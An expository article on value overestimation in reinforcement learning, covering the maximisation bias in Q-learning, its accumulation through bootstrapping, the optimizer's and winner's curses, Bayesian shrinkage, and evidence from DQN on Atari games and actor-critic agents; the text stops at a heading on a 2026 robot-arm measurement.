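# Value overestimation in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from false beliefs that pay strategically

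## Learned action values and what it means for them to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. The agent estimates how much reward will follow from each action it might take. These estimates are often higher than the reward its behaviour then brings, an error called value overestimation. It has a mainly statistical cause, which is that common learning rules use the highest of several noisy estimates as if it were accurate. Thrun and Schwartz first investigated the effect in 1993, and researchers have since built a family of estimators to correct it. From outside, an inflated estimate can look like a different kind of error, a false belief that persists because other agents respond to it in ways that benefit its holder. To tell the two apart, we need to state exactly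 what the agent is estimating.

### States, actions and returns

At each step of a reinforcement-learning task, the agent is in some state *s* (for example, the current screen of a video game or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action *a*, receives a number *r* called the reward, and arrives in a new state *s′*. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games, and start again after each one. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

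What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting in experiments on Atari games, a reward that comes 100 steps after the next one is weighted at about 37% of its size. A reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 100.

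The action value, or Q-value, of an action a in a state s is the expected return from taking a in s and then following a given policy π. It is written q_π(s, a). The return is averaged over chance, since the same action in the same state may lead to different outcomes. An action value also depends on the policy followed afterward. For example, a strong opening move in chess is worth little to a player who will blunder on the next turn. The optimal value, q*(s, a), is the highest action value that any policy can achieve for that state and action.

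The agent has no access to these numbers. It has value estimates, written Q(s, a) with a capital Q to distinguish them from the true values. Its greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, improves the estimates one step of experience at a time. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in *s′*, the agent makes this change:

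Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions *a′* available in the new state. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. If the action ends the episode, no further reward follows, so the target is just *r*.

Only the reward in the target comes from the world. The rest is another of the agent's own estimates. Researchers call this bootstrapping. A bootstrapping method updates "without waiting for a final outcome", in the words of the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. An agent could instead play each episode to its end and average the returns it got.

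A task with two states, A and B, illustrates the arithmetic. In A, the only action, *forward*, gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. In B there are two actions, and both end the episode. *Left* always gives 10, while *right* gives 12 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. In this example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0.

In the first episode the agent goes forward. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the estimate for A moves halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. In B the agent goes left and gets 10, so the estimate for going left moves from 0 to 5. In the second episode the target for A is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and A's estimate rises to 3. This happens because the estimate for B rose, since nothing about A has changed between the two episodes. If the agent keeps going left in B, the estimate there approaches 10 and the estimate for A approaches 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is correct.

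A table of estimates works for two states but not for every possible video-game screen, so modern agents use a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the estimates. The best-known design, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses a replay buffer and a target network to keep learning stable. The replay buffer stores recent steps of experience, and the agent trains on random batches from it. The target network is a copy of the main network that computes the targets. The agent holds this copy fixed for a while and then refreshes it.

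Finding the action with the highest estimated value is easy when there are 18 joystick actions, but harder when an action is a set of continuous motor forces. Actor-critic agents therefore use an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate their values. The critic learns from targets much like the one above, and the actor shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values.

### Too high compared with what

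Whether a learned action value is an overestimate depends on what it is compared with. For Q-learning, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines Q(s, a) as an overestimate when it exceeds the true action value of the policy that is greedy with respect to Q itself. The alternative is to compare Q(s, a) with the optimal value.

The same estimate can be too high for the agent's own behaviour and too low for the best possible behaviour. Suppose the agent in the two-state task has an estimate of 7.5 for *left* after going left twice. It then tries *right* twice and is lucky both times, so its estimate for *right* rises from 0 to 6 and then to 9, and *right* becomes the greedy choice in B. The true value of *right* is 6, so the agent expects 3 more than it will get on average by going right. But the best action in B is worth 10, so its estimate is still 1 below what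 an optimal player would expect there.

No policy has a higher value than the optimal one, so any estimate above the optimal value is also above the value of the agent's own policy. But an estimate can exceed the value of the agent's own policy without exceeding the optimal value, as the 9 does.

Experiments use the agent's own policy because nobody knows the optimal value of a position in most Atari games, and finding it would amount to solving the game. Researchers can find the value of the agent's policy by running it and adding up the discounted rewards. Readers still have to check which value a paper uses for comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) states its main theorem in terms of the optimal value but compares its Atari estimates with the returns of the learned policy.

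### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to measure error in an agent's value estimates is to let the agent play, record its estimate for each action it takes, compute the discounted return that followed, and subtract the average return from the average estimate. A positive result means overestimation. Averages are necessary because any single return depends partly on luck.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. After every 250,000 steps of training, they pause and let the agent play for 125,000 steps, keeping only completed episodes. The agent plays almost greedily, with one action in a thousand chosen at random. This differs slightly from the policy being tested, but a strictly greedy agent can get stuck permanently. In *Breakout*, for example, the player has to press "fire" to launch a new ball, which an agent will never do if its greedy action is anything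 else. The experimenters clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so they also clip the rewards in the measured returns to keep the estimates and returns on the same scale.

One part of the procedure is slightly circular, because it uses the estimates being tested. The experimenters cut off games that run past 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps, and substitute the agent's own final estimate for the rest of the return. The effect is small because, at γ = 0.99, that estimate is discounted to less than 0.005 of its size about 530 steps before the cut-off, so it hardly affects the returns for over 98% of the steps in such an episode. In 37 of the 57 games tested, no cut-off occurred.

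Other groups have made this comparison differently. Van Hasselt and colleagues tracked the average estimate throughout training but compared it with the returns of the best policy at the end, so only the final stretch of the curve in their plots has a matching true value. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) studied actor-critic agents on simulated walking and hopping tasks. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. They started those episodes from states in the replay buffer, some of which only earlier versions of the agent would have visited. Since the results depend on which states are averaged, figures from different papers are not directly comparable even when the tasks match.

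### Bias, variance and calibration

An estimate can be too high by accident. The lucky agent that estimated *right* at 9 might have drawn two zeros in another run and estimated it at 0. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many such runs, and variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. An unbiased estimator with high variance can still be far off in any single run. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that, during training, such an estimator can still overestimate values in some regions of the state space and so harm the policy. Experimental papers usually use "overestimation bias" more loosely, to mean the average gap between estimated and true values over many states in a few training runs. Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, used five runs per game.

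Calibration is a third property. A value estimate is calibrated if, among all the states to which the agent assigns the same number, the outcomes match that number on average. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to reinforcement learning by using the one-step target as the outcome, since full returns are often not available in stored data. For a fixed policy, with V(s) as the estimate for a state, their condition is

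V(s) = average of r + γV(s′) over all states with the same estimate as *s*.

True values are always calibrated, but calibrated estimates may still be wrong, because errors can cancel within a group of states that share the same estimate. For example, an agent might rate ten states at 10 when five are worth 4 and five are worth 16, with the episode ending after one step. Its ratings are calibrated, even though each is off by 6.

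Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the total error is at most the calibration error plus what they call refinement error, up to a factor that grows with the discount factor and with the mismatch between the data and the policy. Refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the agent's numbers. If an agent rates every state at double its worth, relabelling removes the error completely. In the example of the ten states, relabelling does nothing, because good and bad states are all rated 10 and would all get the same new number.

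Experiments on overestimation report an average gap, which is a coarser measure than accuracy or calibration. The gap can be zero for an agent that overrates its best states and underrates its worst ones by the same amount, even though that agent is neither accurate nor calibrated. A large positive gap is more informative, because a well-calibrated agent would not show one on the states for which its calibration holds.

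### In what sense the agent believes it

Calling a value estimate a belief is convenient and modestly justified. The estimate represents something outside the agent, the return that will follow. Anyone can check the estimate by running the policy, and the agent acts on it.

Philosophers of cognitive science have defended versions of this reading. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that reinforcement learning lets us describe action-oriented cognition in terms of representations. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, starts from the actor-critic framework as a model of signals in the brain. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* summarises his account as saying that the system holds a single figure for a behaviour's expected reward, and that the prediction error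 (the bracketed difference in the Q-learning update) indicates how inaccurate that figure is.

According to the same summary, a system of this kind has no component that represents causes. It stores a number for going right but has no representation of why going right would lead to reward, and the update does not require it to be able to report that number or reason about it. "Belief" here can only mean an internal estimate that has a truth condition and helps determine which actions the system chooses.

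The prediction error is also not a reliable check on the estimate, because it can be zero when two wrong estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose the agent in the two-state task settles on 9.1 for A while still rating *right* at 9. The target for A is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so the prediction error at A is zero, although the greedy policy will earn only 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 from there.

A sharper objection to the claim that the agent acts on the number is that a greedy agent uses only the ranking of its estimates. If the same amount c is added to the estimate of every action in a state, the ranking doesn't change, and neither does the agent's choice. It goes right when the estimates are 7.5 for *left* and 9 for *right*, and it still goes right when they are 107.5 and 109, so an observer could not discover the extra 100 from its choices in that state. The same is true of the actor-critic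 agents that Fujimoto and colleagues study. Their actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate as the action varies, and adding a constant across all actions leaves that slope unchanged.

Van Hasselt and colleagues accept the point for uniform errors, but reply that real errors differ between states and between actions, and so disturb the ranking. Because of bootstrapping, even a perfectly uniform shift within one state can also change the agent's choice in an earlier state. Suppose state A has a second action, *stop*, which pays 12 and ends the episode. It is the right choice, since going forward is worth 10 at best. Adding 100 to both actions in B leaves their ranking unchanged, but the target for going forward from A becomes 1 + 0.9 × 109 = 99.1. Once the agent has learned from that target, it will go forward instead of stopping for 12.

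Overestimation can still do harm, but the objection limits what we can conclude from a measured gap. An agent whose estimates average 3 points above its returns may overestimate every action by 3 points, or it may overestimate one poor action by enough to prefer it. The average gap is the same in both cases because it includes only the actions the agent chose.

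## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The Q-learning target includes the maximum of several estimates, which tends to be too high even when each estimate is right on average. This error can arise in a single choice between two actions, even without bootstrapping, though bootstrapping can make it much larger.

### Two actions that are worth nothing

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0. The agent's estimate for each is either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is unbiased, since over many runs of the same experiment it averages 0. Four cases are equally likely:

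| Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The highest estimate averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, although the best action is worth 0. The maximum is too high whenever at least one error is positive, and too low only when both are negative.

The error is positive only because the agent takes the higher of the two estimates. If it took the lower one, it would get −0.5 on average from the same noise. The calculation doesn't involve what the agent wants or how anyone else might respond to its estimates.

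### The general inequality

The same thing happens with any number of actions and any kind of noise. If X₁, …, Xₘ are the estimates for m actions and E stands for the average over runs, then

E[ max Xᵢ ] ≥ max E[ Xᵢ ]

In every run, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any given action, so its average over runs is at least as high as that action's average estimate. This includes the action with the highest average estimate, so the average of the highest estimate is never below the highest average estimate. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that, for a convex function such as the maximum, the average of the outputs is never below the output at the average input.

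According to van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), Q-learning's mistake is to use a sample of the expected maximum in its target when it needs the maximum expected value. Wagenbach and Sabatelli, in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022), trace the issue to a 1961 paper by Clark on the greatest of a set of random variables.

The two sides are equal only if one particular action has the highest estimate, alone or tied, in every run. The maximum is never below that action's estimate, so their averages can match only if the two never differ. This condition holds when the best action is so far ahead that errors can't put another estimate above it, as with true values of 10 and 0 and errors of at most 1. When the true values are fixed, it also holds if all the estimates have the same error in each run. If both estimates in the example above always have the same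 error, the maximum is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the excess disappears. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is +1 in every run and the excess doubles to 1.

### How large the excess is

The first formula for the size of the error comes from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They considered one Q-learning update in which the m actions available in the next state all have the same true value, and the estimates have independent errors spread uniformly between −e and e. On average, the target is then too high by

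γ · e · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

If the errors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the highest of m independent uniform errors averages m/(m + 1), for example 2/3 for two errors. Converting back to the original range of −e to e makes this average e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target discounts the maximum by γ, so the average excess is γe(m − 1)/(m + 1). With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the excess is 0.33 for two actions, 0.77 for eight and 0.97 for 100.

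The excess is proportional to e, so more accurate estimates reduce it, but when actions are tied, any remaining error still produces some excess. For errors of this kind, the formula gives the maximum excess, which occurs when all the actions are equally good. The excess is zero when the error range of the best action does not overlap with that of the runner-up. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, than in game playing, where there are often only a few good moves. Later experiments nevertheless found overestimates in every Atari video game tested.

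Uniform errors can never exceed e, so the excess levels off as actions are added. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so the excess keeps growing, though each extra action adds less than the one before. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, calculates the excess for options of equal value with independent normal errors. Its figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), are 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options the excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

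When the options differ in value, the one with the highest estimate may not be the best, so it matters which option's value the estimate is compared with. The average gap between the highest estimate and the value of the best option is the maximization bias. Smith and Winkler instead compare the highest estimate with the value of the option chosen, as experiments on agents do, and call the average gap the expected disappointment. It is at least as large as the maximization bias.

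Smith and Winkler's example has three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with normal estimation errors of standard deviation 1. The original paper gave incorrect figures for disappointment, the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's value, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction with substantially larger ones. The withdrawn figures appear to be the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best option's value. At Δ = 2, for example, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time and almost always picks the one worth 0 otherwise, so the chosen option is worth about 0.92 × 2 = 1.84 on average. Adding the corrected disappointment of 0.21 gives an average highest estimate of 2.05, which exceeds the best option's value by 0.05, the same as the withdrawn figure. If this reading is right, the two sets of numbers are as follows:

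| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Excess over the best option | Excess over the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Both gaps are largest when the options are equally good, so no option is a wrong choice. In a one-off decision of this kind, the only harm is a false expectation. The harm is greater in reinforcement learning, because the agent uses that expectation as a learning target.

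### A bound that does not need independent errors

Thrun and Schwartz assumed independent errors, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the errors of function approximators usually are not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result that avoids the assumption. Take a state in which all m actions have the same optimal value V. Suppose the errors in the m estimates add up to exactly zero and the average of their squares is C, which is greater than zero. Then

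highest estimate ≥ V + √( C / (m − 1) )

This result holds for every individual set of errors that meets the conditions, without averaging over runs. To prove it by contradiction, suppose every error is below b = √(C/(m − 1)). The errors add up to zero but are not all zero, so some are negative, and the number n that are positive or zero is at most m − 1. These n errors total less than nb, so the negative errors also total less than nb in size. The squares of the n errors then add up to less than nb², and the squares of the negative ones to less than (nb)². Together that is less than n(n + 1)b², which is at most (m − 1)m · C/(m − 1) = mC. But the squares add up to exactly mC by assumption, so at least one error must reach b.

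The bound gets smaller as the number of actions grows, whereas the excess in the previous examples gets larger. This is because a lower bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, which here puts all the underestimation into one action and spreads the balancing overestimation evenly over the rest. With ten actions and C = 1, nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and one is too low by 3. Adding actions makes each overestimate smaller. Errors rarely fall into this pattern. When van Hasselt and colleagues drew independent normal errors instead, the average excess rose with the number of actions. For ten actions it is 1.54, as Smith and Winkler calculated, against a bound of 0.33.

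The theorem's conditions are quite restrictive. In the two-action example at the start, only the two mixed cases satisfy them, because the errors there are +1 and −1. In the other two cases, both estimates are off in the same direction. More generally, any set of errors can be split into an average error, which all the actions share, and each action's difference from that average. The theorem applies to the differences. If the average error is negative enough, the highest estimate will still be too low.

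The theorem also depends on the actions having equal values. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 0, and the errors are −1 and +1. The errors add up to zero, but the highest estimate is 9, below the true maximum of 10. The theorem therefore shows that errors of any origin can push the maximum up, even when they depend on one another, but not that they do so in every state.

### Where the errors come from

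Random rewards are the simplest source of noise in value estimates. If an agent estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards it receives, every average is unbiased and its only error is sampling noise, which shrinks with more samples. Van Hasselt's 2010 analysis concerns this case, and it applies even to an agent that stores a separate estimate for every state and action in a table.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli tested how much reward noise contributes to overestimation. In their three-by-three grid, each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability. Q-learning overestimated the value of the starting state by 14.43 points. When they replaced the latest reward in the target with a running average of past rewards, it underestimated the value by 1.42 points. Errors build up over several steps in this task, so the original overestimate is far larger than a single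 maximum would produce. They also tuned the length of the running average and describe their results as preliminary. Still, the size of the change suggests that most of the error came from reward noise.

Overestimation can also occur without noise. Thrun and Schwartz studied function approximators, such as neural networks, which estimate the values of many states with a limited set of adjustable parameters. An approximator that is too inflexible to represent the true values will make errors no matter how much data it gets.

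A more flexible approximator can make the overestimation worse, as an example constructed by van Hasselt and colleagues shows. The state is a single number, there are ten actions, and in any given state all ten have the same true value, which varies smoothly with the state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at whole-number states from −6 to 6. They left out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action, so that the ten fitted curves would differ even though nothing in the procedure was random.

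A polynomial of degree 6 was not flexible enough to pass through all of its points, so it was wrong even at some of the states whose true values it was fitted to. A polynomial of degree 9 could fit its points, but it strayed further from the true curve between them. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state with either polynomial, and the excess was larger with degree 9. Learning agents are usually in a similar position, with a flexible network and data from only some of the states they will have to evaluate.

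### Auctions and investment decisions

Economists call a close relative of this effect the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, and so often pays too much. According to the Experimental Economics Center (2006), Capen, Clapp and Campbell first worked out the mathematics in 1971 for bids on oil leases.

Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, predicting that the average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. Bazerman and Samuelson ran a version of this with MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University and reported it in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*. Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015) reports that each jar held coins or paper clips worth $8.00, and that the students' estimates averaged $5.13 while the winning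 bids averaged $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. Although the students undervalued the jars by $2.87 on average, their estimates varied enough that the average winning bid still exceeded the true value.

Bidders in an auction may have strategic reasons to bid more or less than they think the object is worth, but the winner's curse would occur even if they all bid exactly what they believed. Competition isn't necessary either, because the other bidders contribute to the curse only by supplying more estimates. In Q-learning, one agent holds all the estimates, and each is for a different action.

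The optimizer's curse, described by Smith and Winkler, is closer to Q-learning because it concerns a single decision-maker with several options. In their example, a company pays consultants $50,000 to estimate the value of each of its alternatives, when finding the true values might cost millions. The consultants are honest and their estimates are unbiased. If the company always picks the alternative with the highest estimate, it should still expect that alternative to be worth less than estimated, on average.

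The same bias affects companies that test many changes to a website and use the same experiments to pick the winners and to report how well they work. Mudd et al. (2025) note that the reported effects are too high, and that the bias grows with the sampling noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's true value. Before the analysis, the decision-maker assigns a probability distribution to the true values, called the prior, and describes how accurate the estimates are. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's average true value given the estimates, called the posterior mean, and picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

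If the prior and the errors are both normal, the calculation is simple:

posterior mean = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose there are three options, their true values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. Then k is 0.5. The highest of the three raw estimates averages about 1.20, while the option it belongs to is worth only about 0.60. Halving the estimate removes the disappointment exactly.

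Selection doesn't reintroduce the bias. While a raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, a posterior mean is right on average for a given set of estimates, and the decision-maker chooses based on those estimates. The posterior mean of whichever option she picks therefore already takes them into account.

When all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean lowers the expected value of the top option but doesn't change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which option to choose. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 4. An estimate of 5 with error variance 1 shrinks to 4, while an estimate of 6 with error variance 4 shrinks to 3, so the option with the lower raw estimate is the better choice.

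Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where to get the probability distributions. A prior that is wider than the true distribution corrects too little. If the decision-maker in the three-option example believes that the true values have a variance of 4 when it is really 1, she uses k = 0.8. She then expects about 0.96 from an option worth 0.60, so more than half of the original disappointment remains.

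A hierarchical model can reduce the guesswork by estimating the spread of the true values from the noisy estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler use one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author published an overlapping paper with the same kind of analysis a year after theirs. Mudd and co-authors add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

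Standard Q-learning stores one number for each action, with no prior and no record of how reliable that number is. When it takes the maximum, it therefore gives an estimate based on two lucky rewards the same weight as one based on two thousand rewards.

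## How the error spreads through bootstrapping and into actor-critic agents

When a Q-learning target is too high, it raises the estimate for an earlier state. That estimate is then used to compute other targets, where taking another maximum can add more overestimation.

### How a small excess accumulates

Suppose the maximum adds an average excess of d to every target, on top of any excess already in the estimates for the next state. The simplest case is a state where every action pays nothing and leads back to the same state, so all the true values are 0. If the estimates start at 0, the first targets average d. Once the estimates have risen to d, the targets average d + γd, and later d + γd + γ²d. The estimates stop rising at

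d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

This is 20d when γ = 0.95 and 100d when γ = 0.99. For example, at γ = 0.95, an excess of 5 cents per update adds up to an error of one dollar.

The error is smaller in an episode that ends, because the target for the last action is just the reward. With n bootstrapped steps left, the error is d(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or about 8d for ten steps at γ = 0.95.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive a more general version for neural networks, whose estimates never match their targets exactly. If δ is the amount by which an estimate falls short of its target, the estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the expected discounted sum of future δ's. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in that sum. Along a single fixed path with γ = 0.95, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 have a discounted sum with a standard deviation of about 3.2, whereas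 an error of 1 in the same direction at every step adds up to 20. Bootstrapping passes on errors of either sign, but taking the maximum tends to select actions whose estimates are too high, so the errors passed on tend to have the same sign.

### A roulette player who never leaves

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette. The player can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away, which pays nothing and ends the game. Every bet leads back to the same state, and the player never runs out of money. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, so the best policy is to walk away immediately. With γ = 0.95, betting forever has a discounted return of about −$1.05.

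In each trial, van Hasselt updated the estimates for all 171 actions. With a "linear" learning rate, where the step size for an action's nth update is 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. With step sizes of 1/n^0.8, which shrink more slowly, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64.

Much of this error probably dates from the first few trials. The first step size is 1, so the first update replaces an estimate with its target. A winning $1 bet on a single number returns $36, a profit of $35, so if one wins in the first trial, its estimate becomes $35. In the second trial, the target for every other bet then includes 0.95 × 35 = $33.25, even if the bet loses.

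By trial 100,000 the noise is almost gone, and the values of all the bets are within 4 cents of one another. The average target is now about 0.95 × 22.67 − 0.05 = $21.48, more than a dollar below the estimates, so the estimates are falling. But because the step size is 1/100,000, each update lowers them by only about a thousandth of a cent.

### Why convergence in the limit does not help

Tabular Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values under certain conditions. The usual ones are that there are finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, the rewards have finite variance, and the agent updates every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must also sum to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. Both of van Hasselt's schedules satisfy these conditions. The estimates of $22 are consistent with the theorem because it guarantees convergence only in the limit,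 not within any given number of updates.

In the roulette example, once the noise has gone, the nth update with a linear learning rate (1/n) multiplies the excess by 1 − 0.05/n, so the excess shrinks in proportion to n^−0.05. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many trials, so an excess remaining after 100,000 trials would halve only after about 100 billion. With step sizes of 1/n^0.8, it would halve after a total of about 340,000.

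The exponent of 20 is 1/(1 − γ). *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves more generally that convergence time depends exponentially on 1/(1 − γ) with a linear learning rate, but only polynomially with step sizes of 1/n^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1. The paper also gives an example in which the exponential delay is unavoidable with a linear rate.

Agents with neural networks don't meet the conditions. They don't store their values in a table, and many use a constant step size, so noise keeps entering their estimates for as long as they train. In *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu write that the standard step-size choices lead to either persistent bias or prohibitively slow convergence. They analyse a schedule in which the step size falls linearly to zero by the end of training.

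### When the errors change what the agent does

Walking away from the roulette table ends the game, so its target contains no other value estimate and its value stays at exactly 0. Only the bets are overestimated, so the greedy policy bets forever. If walking away were overestimated by the same amount, the ranking would be correct and the player would leave.

Bootstrapping tends to make errors uneven in this way, because actions with more steps ahead of them accumulate more excess. Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a reward of 5, or take a route that is truly worth 4 and has ten bootstrapped steps to go. With γ = 0.95 and an excess of only 0.2 per target, the estimate for the route is about 4 + 1.6 = 5.6, so the agent wrongly takes it. Errors also vary for other reasons, such as some states having noisier rewards or less data.

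An agent can partly correct an overestimate by acting on it, because it tries the overrated action and observes the reward. Van Hasselt notes that an agent that mostly follows its greedy policy samples overestimated actions more often than others, which can reduce the error. But experience directly corrects only the reward in the target. A bet that loses a dollar still has a target of about $20 if the estimates for the next state are around $22.

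### DQN's estimates on Atari games

The roulette example has very noisy rewards, so it was not obvious that a deep network playing a deterministic video game would have the same problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues chose DQN on Atari games partly because the setting favoured Q-learning, with a flexible network and games that had no randomness of their own.

They trained DQN with its original settings on 49 games. For each game, a network with about 1.5 million parameters learned from 200 million frames of play, which took about a week on one graphics processor. They then compared the agent's average value estimates during training with the returns of its best policy.

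They plotted the results for six games, with six training runs each. DQN's estimates consistently ended well above the returns. On *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates climbed so high that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The agent's scores on those two games started to fall when the overestimation began. The researchers found some overestimation in all 49 games, but it was not always harmful. In *Pong*, DQN slightly overestimated its returns and still played optimally.

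A comparison with Double DQN gives better evidence than the timing that overestimation lowered the scores on *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*. Double DQN is an otherwise identical agent that chooses the next action with one network and values it with another. Training was much more stable with this one change to the target, which suggests that overestimation was the cause. The timing alone does not prove this, because a policy that deteriorates for some other reason also earns less than its estimates predict, and Q-learning with neural networks can be unstable for reasons unrelated to the maximum.

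### An actor can do the selecting

In the deep deterministic policy gradient method (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions, the actor outputs a single action for each state, and the critic's target uses the estimate for that action:

target = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

This formula contains no maximum. The selection happens in the actor's update, which moves the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. Some of that rise may be real and some may be error.

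A made-up case shows the effect. Suppose an action consists of two forces, x and y, both currently 0. Its true value near this point is x, so only the first force matters. The critic's estimate is x + y. Its error, y, is zero at the current action and averages zero around it, being positive on one side and negative on the other. The actor takes a step of length 0.1:

| Direction of the step | Critic's estimate afterwards | True value afterwards |
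|---|---|---|
| Steepest rise in the critic's estimate | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Steepest rise in the true value | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The real actor is updated using only the critic's estimates, so it takes the step in the top row. This moves it to the side where the critic overestimates the value, giving twice the true figure.

Fujimoto and colleagues turn this into a general argument. They start from a policy π and compare two small updates of equal length. One follows the slope of the critic's estimate Q and gives a policy π_critic. The other follows the slope of the true value q_π, which the agent does not know, and gives π_true. If the step is small enough, following the critic's slope raises the critic's estimate at least as much as any other step of that length, so on average over states

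E[ Q(s, π_critic(s)) ] ≥ E[ Q(s, π_true(s)) ]

For the same reason, following the true slope raises the true value at least as much:

E[ q_π(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_critic(s)) ]

To connect the two, they assume that the critic does not undervalue the truly improved policy on average, or E[ Q(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_true(s)) ]. Putting the three inequalities together gives

E[ Q(s, π_critic(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_critic(s)) ]

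So the critic usually overvalues the actions the actor has just moved to, and never undervalues them. The two sides can be equal, for example if the critic's only error is a constant added to every action's value, because the slopes are then identical.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about the critic. If the critic's estimate in the example were x + y − 0.2, the actor would take the same step, but the estimate afterwards would be −0.059, below the true value. The argument therefore shows that the actor's update pushes the error upward from its starting value, and that the result is an overestimate if the critic was not already too low.

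The result also depends on the steps being the same length. If the critic's slope were three times as steep as the true one and the actor's step grew with it, the actor could move further in a good direction and reach a higher true value than the comparison step would. For this case, Fujimoto and colleagues use a stronger assumption, that the critic is right on average along the first part of the path towards π_true. The inequality applies to a single update rather than a whole training run, because the value q_π is the return from taking the new action once and then going back to the old policy.

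In actor-critic agents, as in Q-learning, overestimation can build up over many updates through bootstrapping. The actor can add to the error by shifting towards an overrated action, because the critic's targets then use the inflated estimate for that action.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG for a million steps on each of two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both.

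Another of their experiments on Hopper helps to separate the effects of bootstrapping and selection. They varied how quickly the target network follows the main one, including a version that copies it at every step, which in effect removes the separate target network. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed, although they fluctuated more without a separate target network. When the actor was also learning from the critic, fast-moving target networks made the estimates diverge. The critic bootstrapped in both cases, so bootstrapping alone does not explain the divergence, which occurred only when the actor kept moving towards actions the critic overrated.

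### A measurement on a robot arm in 2026

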